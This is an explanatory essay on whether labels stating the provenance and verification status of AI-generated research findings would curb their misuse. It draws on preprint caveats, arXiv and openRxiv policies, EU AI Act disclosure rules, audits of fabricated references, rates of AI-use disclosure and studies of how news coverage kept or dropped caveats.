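# Would a status label on AI-generated research findings limit their misuse?

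## What a status label says and what it would have to do

A status label is a notice attached to a research finding that describes how far anyone has checked the finding, how it was produced, or both. Preprints have carried one such label, "not peer reviewed," for years. Some AI-generated research now carries a similar notice that the result is provisional or that no expert has verified it. The hope is that a wrong result will do less harm if everyone who encounters it knows its status. That depends on what the label states and what people do with it once it is attached.

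### Peer review and preprints

Peer review is the check that scientific journals traditionally run before they publish. A journal's editors send a manuscript to outside experts, called referees, who look for weaknesses in its assumptions, methods and conclusions. According to medRxiv, a website for unpublished health research, editors typically publish only once they are satisfied that the authors have dealt with the referees' concerns. The process is slow and fallible. *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021), a survey of preprint services, points to studies in which referees missed errors, and to rejected work that went on to win Nobel Prizes.

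A preprint is a manuscript that its authors make public before or during peer review. Physicists have posted preprints on the server arXiv since the early 1990s. Biologists got bioRxiv in 2013, and medRxiv opened for medicine in June 2019. Kirkham, Penfold and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic examination of preprint platforms*, found 44 platforms that accepted biomedical work. Thirty-three gave details of how they screened submissions, mostly for scope, plagiarism and legal or ethical problems. Only 14 involved researchers with expertise in the subject, and only three (Research Square, bioRxiv and medRxiv) checked for unfounded medical claims. The label "not peer reviewed" therefore covers manuscripts that have had very different amounts of checking. *Preprints in the Public Eye* (2021), a set of labelling principles from ASAPbio, a group that promotes preprints in biology, notes that even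 on a single server, scrutiny can range from none to extensive evaluation by several experts.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought preprints new kinds of readers. Researchers posted 22,691 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv in the first five months of 2020, up from 14,078 in the last five months of 2019, according to *Preprints in times of COVID19* (Ravinetto, Caillet and colleagues, 2021). Readers viewed the COVID-19 preprints more than 15 times as often as the others, according to work by the immunologist Jonny Coates cited in The Open Notebook's *Problems with Preprints* (2020). Many of the new readers were journalists, politicians and officials with no experience of how science gets published, so the notice had to prompt the caution that scientists apply out of professional habit.

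### The notice on the page

On its description page, medRxiv describes preprints as preliminary reports not certified by peer review. It says that nobody should rely on them to guide clinical practice or health-related behaviour, and that they "should not be ...". Elsewhere, medRxiv urges journalists to stress that the work may be wrong and that the medical community has yet to evaluate it. The request to clinicians is close to a prohibition, but journalists may report a preprint as long as they do not present it as settled. bioRxiv has a plainer standing notice that nobody has reviewed, edited or typeset the articles before posting. The Open Notebook reported that during the pandemic bioRxiv also flagged manuscripts about the virus as preliminary and not conclusive.

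A label's placement matters as much as its wording. In late 2020 medRxiv ran its caution as a banner across the top of its web pages, according to KevinMD's *Be careful when using preprint servers for medical research reports* (2020). The caution is less prominent in the PDF, the form in which people save and forward papers. For example, *Predictors of symptomatic laboratory-confirmed SARS-COV-2 reinfection* (Murillo-Zamora, Hernandez-Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a study of about 100,000 Mexican COVID-19 patients, states on its first page that the work "should not be used to guide clinical practice". The later pages have only the words "which was not certified by peer review", in parentheses inside a sentence about copyright. Anyone who forwards a screenshot of the results table passes on, at most, those words.

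Even the parenthesis can be missing from other formats. The plain-text version of a 2025 medRxiv preprint by Feng, Yazdani and colleagues, *Synthesizing evidence regarding artificial intelligence generated radiological reports based on medical images*, contains no statement about peer review. Near the end, it lists the manuscript as "Accepted" on the same date it arrived. The acceptance must be medRxiv's own, since the server does not post papers that a journal has already accepted, but a person or program reading only the text could easily mistake it for a journal's.

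Status also changes after posting. When authors withdraw a preprint, medRxiv posts their reasons and puts a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDF of every version, while leaving the original accessible. ASAPbio also wants servers to show when a journal has published the paper and link to the published version. Copies downloaded before these updates don't show them.

Several critics have asked for a stronger mark. *Preprints in medical research*, a statement of principles for medical journals, called for a mark, such as a watermark, in every accessible form of the document. Ravinetto and colleagues proposed a red one on each page, with the words "Caution—Not Peer Reviewed", because the caveat "should not be divorced from preprints when they circulate". (A caveat is any statement that limits how much people should rely on a finding; a label is a standardised caveat.) They also preferred "unrefereed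 manuscript" to "preprint", which suggests to outsiders that print will follow and sounds much like "Epub ahead of print", the tag for articles that have already passed review.

### "Epistemic status"

Bloggers developed a looser kind of label. In 2011 a blogger known as muflax, in *Epistemic State*, explained the markers of belief at the top of each essay on the site. muflax wanted to keep old texts after a change of mind, but feared that without a marker "someone might think I still endorsed them". Raemon (2018), *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed building a field for such labels into the web forum LessWrong. A commenter on that proposal, quanticle, wrote that the writer gwern had adopted the markers and given them a fixed vocabulary of probability, borrowed from US intelligence estimates, and that the blogger Scott Alexander had then turned them into free text, mainly as a disclaimer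 on speculative posts.

Posts on a few forums now commonly open with an "epistemic status" ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). *Epistemic status*, an explainer on one of these forums, endorses a definition in which the line covers how confident the author is and what tests the argument has passed. The examples it collects include the hours an author spent, the number of people who commented on a draft and, in one case, "Divine revelation". In 2018, quanticle complained that free wording had made the line a place to be witty, and so mostly ignored it. quanticle argued that fixed categories lose nuance for the writer but let readers compare posts. The preprint notice has the opposite fault, because it is so standardised that careful and careless trials carry the same wording.

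An epistemic status is also the author's own opinion. Even if the author honestly reports being 60% sure, readers don't know whether anyone else has checked the finding.

### Provenance and verification status

That difference matters more when the author may be a machine. A label can include a finding's provenance, which is who or what produced it and by what process. It can also include the finding's verification status, which is the set of checks it has passed, such as peer review, replication or a machine-checked proof. Either can change while the other stays the same, as in these four cases. Here, an AI-generated finding is one whose substance, not just its wording, came mainly from an AI system.

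| Finding | Provenance | Verification status |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital team's study, posted yesterday as a preprint | Human | None beyond the server's screening |
| A paper produced by an AI system and approved by a journal's referees | AI | Peer review |
| A theorem proved by an AI system, with a formal certificate (a proof written so that a program such as Lean can check every step) | AI | Machine-checked proof |
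| An AI system's analysis of patient records that nobody has looked at | AI | None |

The label "AI-generated" fits the last three cases equally well, but the theorem is about as secure as a result can be, the refereed paper has passed a review that is useful but misses some errors, and the analysis of patient records has passed no check. The hospital team's preprint would not carry the label, although no referee has seen it either. Someone who judged reliability by the label would doubt the theorem and trust the preprint, even though the theorem is more reliable.

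Provenance is still useful. When nobody has checked a finding, the track record of the person or system that produced it may be the best evidence available, provided someone has measured that record. Provenance can also tell a checker where to look. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), a policy statement from the organisation behind both servers, treats large numbers of fabricated references and wholly AI-generated conclusions as signs that the authors never reviewed the material critically. But provenance matters less the more a finding has been checked. Once a program has verified every step of a proof, it hardly matters who wrote the steps. The formal statement may still not match the claim people go on to repeat, but human authors can make that mistake too.

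Labelling any use of AI would also be impractical. openRxiv describes AI as now common in the design, execution, analysis and reporting of research, so the label would appear on too many papers to help readers tell them apart. The two servers focus instead on human accountability. Every author must be a verifiable human with an institutional affiliation, and authors who use AI must review the work and contribute to its interpretation. medRxiv also asks authors to describe their use of AI tools in the manuscript, which discloses provenance only to readers who open the paper.

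### What counts as misuse

In January 2021 Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to President Joe Biden, explained at a White House briefing what a preprint was. He told reporters that the research had not been peer reviewed but that one had to pay attention to it because "it gives you good information quickly", according to The Journalist's Resource article *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies*. Fauci used unreviewed work and told his audience that it was unreviewed, and any sensible definition of misuse has to allow that. The World Health Organization's working group on ethics and COVID-19, cited by Ravinetto and colleagues, holds that researchers with information that could help in an emergency have a duty to share it without waiting for a journal. That also requires a definition that allows such use, because the duty would have little point if nobody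 could act on the information.

Misuse is relying on a finding more than its verification status warrants, whether or not the finding later proves true. Suppose a preprint reports that a cheap drug halves deaths. A hospital that makes the drug standard treatment on that evidence alone has misused the finding, even if later trials confirm it. A health ministry could instead announce that the evidence is provisional and pay for a larger trial, which would not be misuse even if the drug turned out to be useless. Ravinetto and colleagues make much the same distinction when they argue that trial results available only as a preprint should not be the sole basis for introducing a treatment.

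How much people should rely on a finding with a given status depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm waiting would do, so some cases will be disputed. Researchers who study the subject often use a proxy that is easier to count, such as whether a news story kept the caveat. The proxy is imperfect because a story can mention peer review in its ninth paragraph under a headline that announces a cure, or omit the word "preprint" while quoting two sceptical experts.

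### Four conditions

The narrower aim of a label is containment, which means keeping people from relying on a wrong finding before someone corrects it. A label can achieve this only if someone attaches it, the people who retell the finding keep it, and the person who finally uses the finding understands the label and acts differently because of it.

It is easiest to ensure that findings carry a label when they are released through a preprint server. The server can put a notice on every paper it posts, and it can also hold work back. For example, openRxiv reserves some research for release after peer review. A company can announce a result in a blog post without going through a server.

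Retention is whether a caveat stays with a finding in downstream reuse, which means any later retelling or use of the finding, whether in news, policy, other papers or the answers of AI systems. The retention rate is the share of retellings that keep the caveat. In 2016 a bioRxiv preprint linking mobile-phone radiation to cancer in rats became one of the most discussed papers of the year. Although bioRxiv displays a disclaimer, *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that some outlets covered the study without mentioning that it was a preprint.

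Readers can misunderstand a status label even when its wording reaches them intact. For example, they may wrongly take "preprint" to mean "about to be printed."

How readers will act on a label is the hardest to predict. *Epistemic status* warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions even when a note at the top calls them rough thoughts, especially if the author is well regarded. A label might even make readers more trusting. In an interview quoted in *Communicate your epistemic status shifts*, the journalist Ezra Klein asked whether "epistemic status, 60%" above a long and aggressive argument makes people careful or persuades them that such a self-critical author must be right.

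Each step depends on the one before, so their success rates multiply. In an invented example where each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, the label works in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If only half of retellings keep the label, that drops to 36%, and if the finding passes through two such retellings before reaching the user, it drops to 18%. Real cases are less simple because a careful user may go back to the original paper and find the label there.

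Evidence that a label meets one condition does not show that it meets the others. A count of labelled papers on a server measures only how often labels are attached. A survey of news stories measures how often they are kept, but not how readers understood them. In an experiment that gives volunteers a labelled article, the researchers have made sure that the label is attached and kept, so even a large effect on those volunteers may mean little if most of the public never sees the label. A bad result is more conclusive, because a label that never reaches a user cannot change what that user does. But the average rate at which labels are kept can mislead, because a label that most newspapers drop may still reach the dozen people who write a treatment guideline, and their decision may matter more than all the newspaper stories together. If someone who has seen a label is cautious, that does not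 prove the label caused the caution, since some people would have waited for better evidence anyway. Only a comparison with similar people who saw the same finding without the label can show whether it had an effect.

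## Which AI-generated findings would carry a label

A preprint server can mark everything it posts as "not peer reviewed", but to label AI-generated findings it has to rely on authors to report how they produced a manuscript. What they report depends on the rules they face and on what they stand to lose by disclosing AI use.

### What the servers require

arXiv allows authors to use AI as long as they disclose it and the research meets its standards, according to Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who plainly had not checked what a language model wrote for them. 404 Media quoted the terms: a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. arXiv needs "incontrovertible evidence", such as references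 to papers that do not exist, or a leftover chatbot remark telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm each case, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reported. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv demands prior peer review only in some cases, and typically stops after three such papers.

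On 1 October arXiv also capped authors at two new submissions per calendar month because its volunteer moderators could not keep up. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault. They rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The ban and the cap may keep some bad papers off the server, but readers learn nothing from them about the papers that are posted.

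openRxiv's October 2026 statement is gentler in tone. bioRxiv and medRxiv had not yet seen the deluge that other archives had, and openRxiv does not want to penalise AI use as such. It does insist on accountable human authors who contribute to the interpretation, and it reserves the right to decline work whose authors have not critically reviewed the AI's contribution. None of the statement's eight principles provides for a notice telling readers that an AI system produced a finding.

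GenRxiv is an archive founded in 2026 for research that AI substantially generated or co-generated. Authors confirm that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy, but the archive requires "no separate disclosure" of what the AI did. The archive's name works as a provenance label for anyone who reads a paper there. But the same label covers studies that an AI system ran from start to finish and studies that it only helped with, and it is lost when somebody copies the text elsewhere.

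All of these rules depend more on the author's sense of responsibility than on the reader's caution. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026) formalize the reasoning behind them in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*. For a claim g, O(g) runs from 0, where humans did all the work, to 1, where language models did. V(g) is 1 once a human-controlled check is complete, and R(g) is the set of people who answer for the claim. An author may present g as warranted only if V(g) = 1 and R(g) includes at least one person, whatever the value of O(g). This is a sensible standard for authors, but readers usually have only the author's word that the check was completed.

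The rules also don't accommodate the label that would be most informative to readers: "An AI system produced this analysis and nobody has checked it." arXiv could use that sentence as the evidence for a suspension, openRxiv could decline the paper because of it, and on GenRxiv it would contradict the one commitment that authors make. So an honest author with an unchecked result has to check it, publish it somewhere else or leave the sentence out.

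### Fabricated references

Fabricated references give a rough idea of how much unchecked AI output gets past such rules. Language models sometimes cite plausible papers that do not exist, and an author who tried to look one up would notice. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. As The Next Web reported, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These papers had passed peer review. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the audit with a second study, gives the audit's total as 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers.

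The second study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, covered three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive mostly of journal articles. It estimated that about 147,000 such citations appeared in 2025. The rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% on PubMed Central.

The two studies' estimates of the rate of made-up references differ widely, but both show a steep rise. Topaz and colleagues' 4,046 citations are about 0.003% of the 126 million references they audited, far below Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive. Peer review seems to give little protection against this kind of error, because Zhao and colleagues found a rate on PubMed Central no lower than on bioRxiv. The counts also don't measure how many findings are wrong, since a sound study can contain a made-up reference and an AI-generated finding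 with a perfect reference list may still be unchecked.

arXiv's moderators do reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with such references. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations get through. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that the ban will change much. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson pointed out that thousands of offending manuscripts reach arXiv each year, and that staff would have to judge every case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few, other authors have little reason to check their references.

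### The label required by EU law

European law requires a label that readers can see. Kovalchuk (2026) notes in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. A person or organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. Guidelines issued by the European Commission (2026) in July include scientific developments among such matters if they may be a subject of public debate. Readers must be able to see the notice without special tools by the time they first encounter the text. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

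The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, who must at least check the facts. It gives academic peer review as an example. A spell-check or an automated review doesn't qualify, and the exemption ends if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after a human has approved the text. An AI-generated book on climate change therefore needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. A research centre can publish an AI-altered blog post without a label if the post passed internal peer review and the centre takes responsibility for it.

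This exemption makes the label more useful than a plain "AI-generated" label, because readers learn something about whether a text was checked as well as how it was produced. Where publishers obey the law, a labelled text is one that AI wrote or altered and that nobody has properly reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for.

But the exemption is wide for research, because the Commission's definition of human review does not require the reviewer to be independent of the author. A scientist who carefully checks an AI-written preprint and takes responsibility for it can probably publish it without a label. The duty also applies to text, not findings, so this part of Article 50 seems to require no label if an AI system does the analysis and a person writes the paper.

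Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their output. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. Such a mark may help a server find AI-written text, but it cannot show whether anyone checked the result.

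### How many authors disclose

Many journals already require authors to disclose AI use, but disclosure is rare. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, which nearly always required disclosure. A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76, or about 0.1%, that disclosed using AI to help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the paper's statistical estimate is that AI use in that quarter was still about 40 times as common as disclosure.

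The policies made little visible difference. Estimated AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, but this may mean very little because so many journals had one. He and Bu caution that some policies may have been too recent to have an effect. Their full-text sample also over-represents open-access publishers.

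Newer counts are higher. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, estimated from a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles that 3.7% of those published in 2025 disclosed AI help with writing. Four in five of the disclosures came from a single publisher, so how a publisher asks for disclosure probably matters a good deal. Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both conferences have disclosure policies. The 0.1% figure therefore no longer fits every field, although it may still be close in some.

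Even where disclosure is common, readers seldom learn from the statements whether AI came up with the hypothesis or who checked the result. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists when authors ought to disclose AI use. Respondents considered disclosure most important for generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses, and more necessary the less a human had been involved. In practice, authors mostly disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code. Respondents also expected authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did not do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements.

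Most of the counts measure help with wording, which limits what they can show about AI-generated findings. Nobody seems to have measured how often authors disclose that an AI system produced the substance of a paper. The higher stakes may make them either more or less candid than they are about wording.

Software that detects AI-written prose cannot make up for missing disclosures. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of the journal *JAMA Network Open*, classified 11.2% of publications as containing AI-generated text by March 2025, while only a few acknowledged AI use. But the detector flagged just 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found even less overlap in economics working papers. The detector flagged only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use, and only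 about one in eight of all the papers it flagged had a disclosure. Detectors also miss AI systems that clean data or run analyses, because this work leaves no trace in the prose, and a label would matter most for findings produced this way.

### Why authors stay silent

Some authors are unsure what AI use they have to disclose. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* (Bradford), a critic named Glynn blames publishers that exempt "light editing" without saying where it ends. Mohapatra and Pruthi found similar vagueness in conference policies. Only 35 of the 65 conferences they examined had a disclosure policy. Most of these follow the policies of four large computing societies, none of which specifies what a disclosure statement should contain.

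Stigma is the more troubling explanation, because clearer rules would not remove it. He and Bu suggest that authors fear editors and referees will doubt their originality or judge them more harshly. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) adds that a bare statement of AI use can count against researchers before anyone has seen how they verified the output. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), the owner of a company that helps academics with their writing says that many researchers think of AI use as something like plagiarism, so they try to hide it, and that the company gets more and more requests to "de-AI" texts. Some authors also know that publishers rarely check.

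An author who discloses AI use therefore exposes the paper to suspicion straight away, while one who doesn't runs a small risk of a penalty later. Heavier penalties help only if they fall on authors who fail to disclose, and without a reliable detector an editor can seldom prove that failure. arXiv's ban depends on traces that careless authors leave behind, and some of these are easy to remove. An author can delete a leftover chatbot remark in seconds, which removes the reader's only clue without improving the science. Fabricated references are a better target because an author has to look up the references to remove the fake ones.

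### What a partial label would mark

If some AI authors disclose and others don't, the label's meaning depends on who discloses. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, half are AI-generated, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. That makes 100 wrong AI-generated papers and 50 wrong papers among the rest.

If every AI-generated paper carries a label, the label marks the riskier half. Someone with time to double-check only the labelled papers would find 100 of the 150 wrong ones. Now suppose that only a tenth of the AI authors disclose, and that they are the careful ones, with 10% of their papers wrong. Then 50 papers carry the label, and five of them are wrong. Of the other 950 papers, 145 are wrong, or about 15%. A reader who trusts labelled papers less would be distrusting the safer group, and double-checking only that group would find five of the 150 wrong papers.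 The table also includes a case in which a random tenth disclose, and one in which AI generates nearly everything.

| Invented case, 1,000 papers | Labelled papers | Wrong among labelled | Wrong among unlabelled | Errors that carry the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half AI-generated, all of these labelled | 500 | 20% | 10% | 100 of 150 |
| Half AI-generated, a random tenth of these labelled | 50 | 20% | 14.7% | 10 of 150 |
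| Half AI-generated, the careful tenth of these labelled | 50 | 10% | 15.3% | 5 of 150 |
| 98% AI-generated, all of these labelled | 980 | 20% | 10% | 196 of 198 |

The second row shows that a low disclosure rate alone does not make the label misleading. Labelled papers are still more likely to be wrong than unlabelled ones, but there are so few of them that the label misses most errors. The label becomes misleading when authors who disclose are careful enough that their labelled papers are wrong less often than the average paper, which in these examples means less than 15% of the time. The harm grows if readers assume that a human did the work in unlabelled papers.

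Authors who disclose AI use are plausibly more careful than those who don't. An author who never read the paper closely enough to notice a chatbot's instructions in it is unlikely to have written a thoughtful statement about AI use. Authors who know they checked everything also have less to fear from disclosing. This is still a guess, because no study has compared the error rates of AI-assisted papers that disclose AI use with those that don't.

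In the last row everyone is honest, but readers learn almost nothing from the label, because 20% of the 980 labeled papers are wrong, compared with 19.8% of all 1,000. A label for any use of AI may already be close to this point. In an August 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, which Cokyasar cites, 84% of 2,430 researchers reported using AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier.

A label for verification status would still distinguish among those 980 papers. It could also avoid selective disclosure if every paper had to carry one. Hahnel (2026), who sees the same flood of submissions at the research repository Figshare, argues for something close to this in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* He wants the status of every contribution to be visible and portable. A server could require authors to state which checks a finding has passed and who did them,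 and print "none stated" when they leave the answer blank. Authors could still lie, but leaving the answer blank would no longer make a paper look safer.

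## What journalists did with preprint caveats

Preprint servers attach a notice to every paper, so they avoid the inconsistent disclosure that weakens a label for AI use. But news readers learn of the notice only if the reporter mentions it. Since 2021, several research teams have counted how often reporters did so.

### How many stories kept the caveat

In January 2021 Alice Fleerackers of Simon Fraser University and colleagues published *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19*, an analysis of 457 news stories. According to The Journalist's Resource, they started with 2,500 COVID-19 preprints that appeared on bioRxiv and medRxiv between January and April 2020, and found more than 10,000 mentions of them in a database of online stories. They then kept only the 100 most cited preprints and the 15 English-language outlets that covered the most preprints. The outlets ranged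 from *The New York Times* and the medical site Medscape to news aggregators such as Yahoo! News.

In *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022) found that 42.5% of the stories they studied did not frame the research as uncertain. A story counted as framing it as uncertain if it used the word "preprint" or described the study as unreviewed, preliminary or in need of verification, even once.

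More than 90% of the stories linked to the preprint, so most readers were one click away from the server's own notice. That figure is probably too high for news in general, because Fleerackers and colleagues found their stories through Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research. Such services mostly depend on links or bibliographic details, as Simons and Schniedermann (2023) point out in *Preprints in the German news media before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The search could easily have missed a story that attributed a finding to "a new study" without linking to it. Such stories may also be less likely to have a caveat, in which case "a little over half" is too high an estimate of the share of stories with one.

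Medscape and *Wired* consistently told readers that the studies they covered were preprints, while *The New York Times* and The Conversation, a site where academics write about research, did so in less than half of their stories. Dailyhunt, an Indian aggregator, linked to the research in only a third of its stories. The Conversation's low rate is surprising because its editorial policy was to avoid unreviewed research altogether, according to Times Higher Education's *Journalists ‘gloss over’ preprints’ unreliability*. A publication with such a policy may have no agreed wording for the preprints it does cover.

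In *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*, Zeng (2023) examined 468 stories about preprints from the first half of 2020 that were never published in a journal. A caveat should matter most for these papers, but 49% of the stories had none, and another 28% used only one of the three kinds Zeng searched for. The most common caveat was the word "preprint", which appeared in 41% of stories, while only 15% mentioned peer review. The true share without a caveat may be higher, because Zeng's search keywords included "early", which also appears in phrases like "early March".

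Zeng also found that caveats were missing from 64% of stories in business news, 57% in general news, 49% in science publications and 24% in medical and biology publications. Newspapers and other traditional media left them out more often than outlets that started online, though Zeng thinks this is mainly because so many of the specialist medical and science publications are online.

Van Schalkwyk and Dudek read 2,684 articles from four news sites by hand rather than searching by keyword, because a trial run had shown that South African stories often didn't use the word "preprint". They found 80 articles that mentioned COVID-19 preprints, 114 preprints in all. In 59% of cases, nothing in the story indicated that the finding was provisional. Another 24% used "preprint" or "not peer reviewed" without explanation, and 11% used a softer hint such as "preliminary findings". Only six mentions, or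 5%, included a clear warning to treat the result with caution. The sample is small and excludes stories from foreign news agencies, but it is the one least likely to have missed unlabelled stories.

The results also depend on whether the word "preprint" alone counts as a caveat. Simons and Schniedermann, who studied 1,006 stories published by seven German outlets between 2018 and 2021, did not count it as one. They argued that the word suggests uncertainty only to readers who already know about the dispute over preprints. To anyone else it may suggest speed, since "pre" means "before". Some reporters used it that way, in phrases like "a preprint study published on Wednesday". Under this stricter rule, 38% of stories about COVID-19 and 14% of the others had a caveat.

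| Study | Stories | Does "preprint" alone count as a caveat? | Share with no caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleerackers and colleagues, 15 English-language outlets | 457 | Yes | 42.5% |
| Zeng, preprints not published in a journal | 468 | Yes | 49% |
| Van Schalkwyk and Dudek, four South African outlets | 80 | Yes | 59% of preprints mentioned |
| Simons and Schniedermann, German stories about COVID-19 | Over 800 | No | 62% |
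| Simons and Schniedermann, other German stories | Under 200 | No | 86% |

In a Brazilian study that van Schalkwyk and Dudek cite, a smaller share of stories, 27.6%, failed to mention that the findings still needed scientific evaluation. Overall, between about a quarter and three-fifths of pandemic stories gave readers no warning, and far fewer stories explained the warning than gave one.

### Whether labelling rose, and whether it lasted

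Fleerackers and colleagues studied only the first months of the pandemic, when many reporters were unfamiliar with preprints. John Inglis, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, told The Journalist's Resource in January 2021 that coverage had since improved. He said that even reporters new to scientific publishing now pointed out the difference between a preprint and a journal article. Inglis gave no figures, and he had a stake in the answer as a co-founder of both servers.

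The German data partly support Inglis. Caveats became more common over time in stories about COVID-19. In stories on other subjects they rose from 10% in 2020 to 22% in 2021, which Simons and Schniedermann take as a sign that the pandemic had made journalists warier of preprints in general. But there were only about 40 such stories each year, so the number with a caveat rose from roughly four to roughly eight. Meanwhile, explanations became rarer. The share of COVID-19 stories that discussed preprints as a type of publication, for example by telling readers that a preprint had yet to pass a journal's review, fell from 22% in 2020 to 13% in 2021. Reporters may have assumed that readers knew the term by then.

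Greater awareness of a preprint's status did not always lead to fairer coverage. In 2020 the virologist Christian Drosten and colleagues posted a preprint arguing that children were as infectious as adults, and warned against reopening schools without limits. About a month later the tabloid *Bild* called the study "grossly false", based on other experts' online comments about it. The German press council reprimanded *Bild* because those comments did not support the wording. One statistician who had criticised the manuscript said they would not have written the criticism if they had known *Bild* was reading. *Bild* had treated ordinary scientific criticism of a draft as a scandal, which is another way of misjudging how settled a finding is.

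Nobody seems to have counted caveats since 2021, though later studies measure how often journalists covered preprints. One of these, *Unreviewed science in the news* (2023), tracked 94 outlets' coverage of 11,538 preprints from four servers between 2014 and 2021. Coverage of COVID-19 preprints surged early in the pandemic, while coverage of preprints on other subjects fell slightly.

*Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) extended the data to the end of 2023. A year into the pandemic, preprints made up 4.5% of all mentions of research in 92 outlets, compared with the 2.4% predicted from the earlier trend. By the end of 2023, the share had fallen to 2.1%, compared with a predicted 3.5%. The number of preprints mentioned in December 2023 was 68% below the forecast.

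Alperin and colleagues believe that journalists became more cautious. Some journalists said as much in interviews, but other things must have contributed, since mentions of journal articles also fell 35% below their own trend. If caution was the main cause, many journalists responded to the risk by avoiding preprints. Avoiding preprints limits the spread of errors more reliably than labeling them does, but it also means that the public hears about some good findings later or never. Alperin and colleagues worry that journalists will be less willing to use preprints in the next emergency.

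Mentions of arXiv preprints showed no such decline and matched the earlier trend exactly. Reporters may have seen less reason for caution because arXiv hosts papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and a mistaken physics paper rarely harms a newspaper reader. But much of the research on AI also appears on arXiv.

### How the caveat gets lost

Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues interviewed 19 health and science journalists from seven publications between July and November 2021 (*Science in motion*, 2022). Most took the problem seriously, weighing the public's need for a finding against the risk that it was wrong. One asked whether readers needed the story now or could wait six to eight weeks for peer review, and usually chose to wait. Many thought it important to tell readers that a study was a preprint, and for some, doing so was company policy.

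Published stories don't match these intentions. Fleerackers (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Unreviewed Science in the News*, concludes that journalists value the caveat but include it inconsistently. They often call a preprint just "research" or "data", or only link to it. The gap may partly reflect who agreed to be interviewed. All 19 journalists covered health or science, but Fleerackers told Medical Xpress (2021) that many of the people reporting on the virus in 2020 had little or no background in either. Specialists might also describe their best work and forget what they do when they are busy. But even these specialists gave several reasons why a caveat might not appear in the story.

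Judging a preprint takes skills and time that reporters often lack. A journalist with a doctorate said that it seldom covered the subject of the paper. Reporters compared the finding with other studies and sent the manuscript to outside scientists, which one reporter described as "my own peer review". When deadlines made this impossible, reporters relied on intuition. One found it "a little scary" how much depended on an individual's gut feeling. A reporter who has decided that a study is sound may feel that it no longer needs a warning. None of the interviewees gave this as a reason, but it would explain how someone who supports labelling could still omit it.

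Habits from covering journal articles probably also affect whether journalists mention a preprint's status. *Making science public*, a review of how journalists use openly available research, notes that many science journalists assume peer review guarantees quality, and that professional organisations have discouraged them from reporting unreviewed work. When they covered journal articles, they had no status to mention because a journal had already checked the work. Some of the interviewed journalists admitted that they let peer review replace their own checks when a deadline was close. One journalist with 25 years' experience had never thought of preprints as a bad thing, but began to have doubts during the interview.

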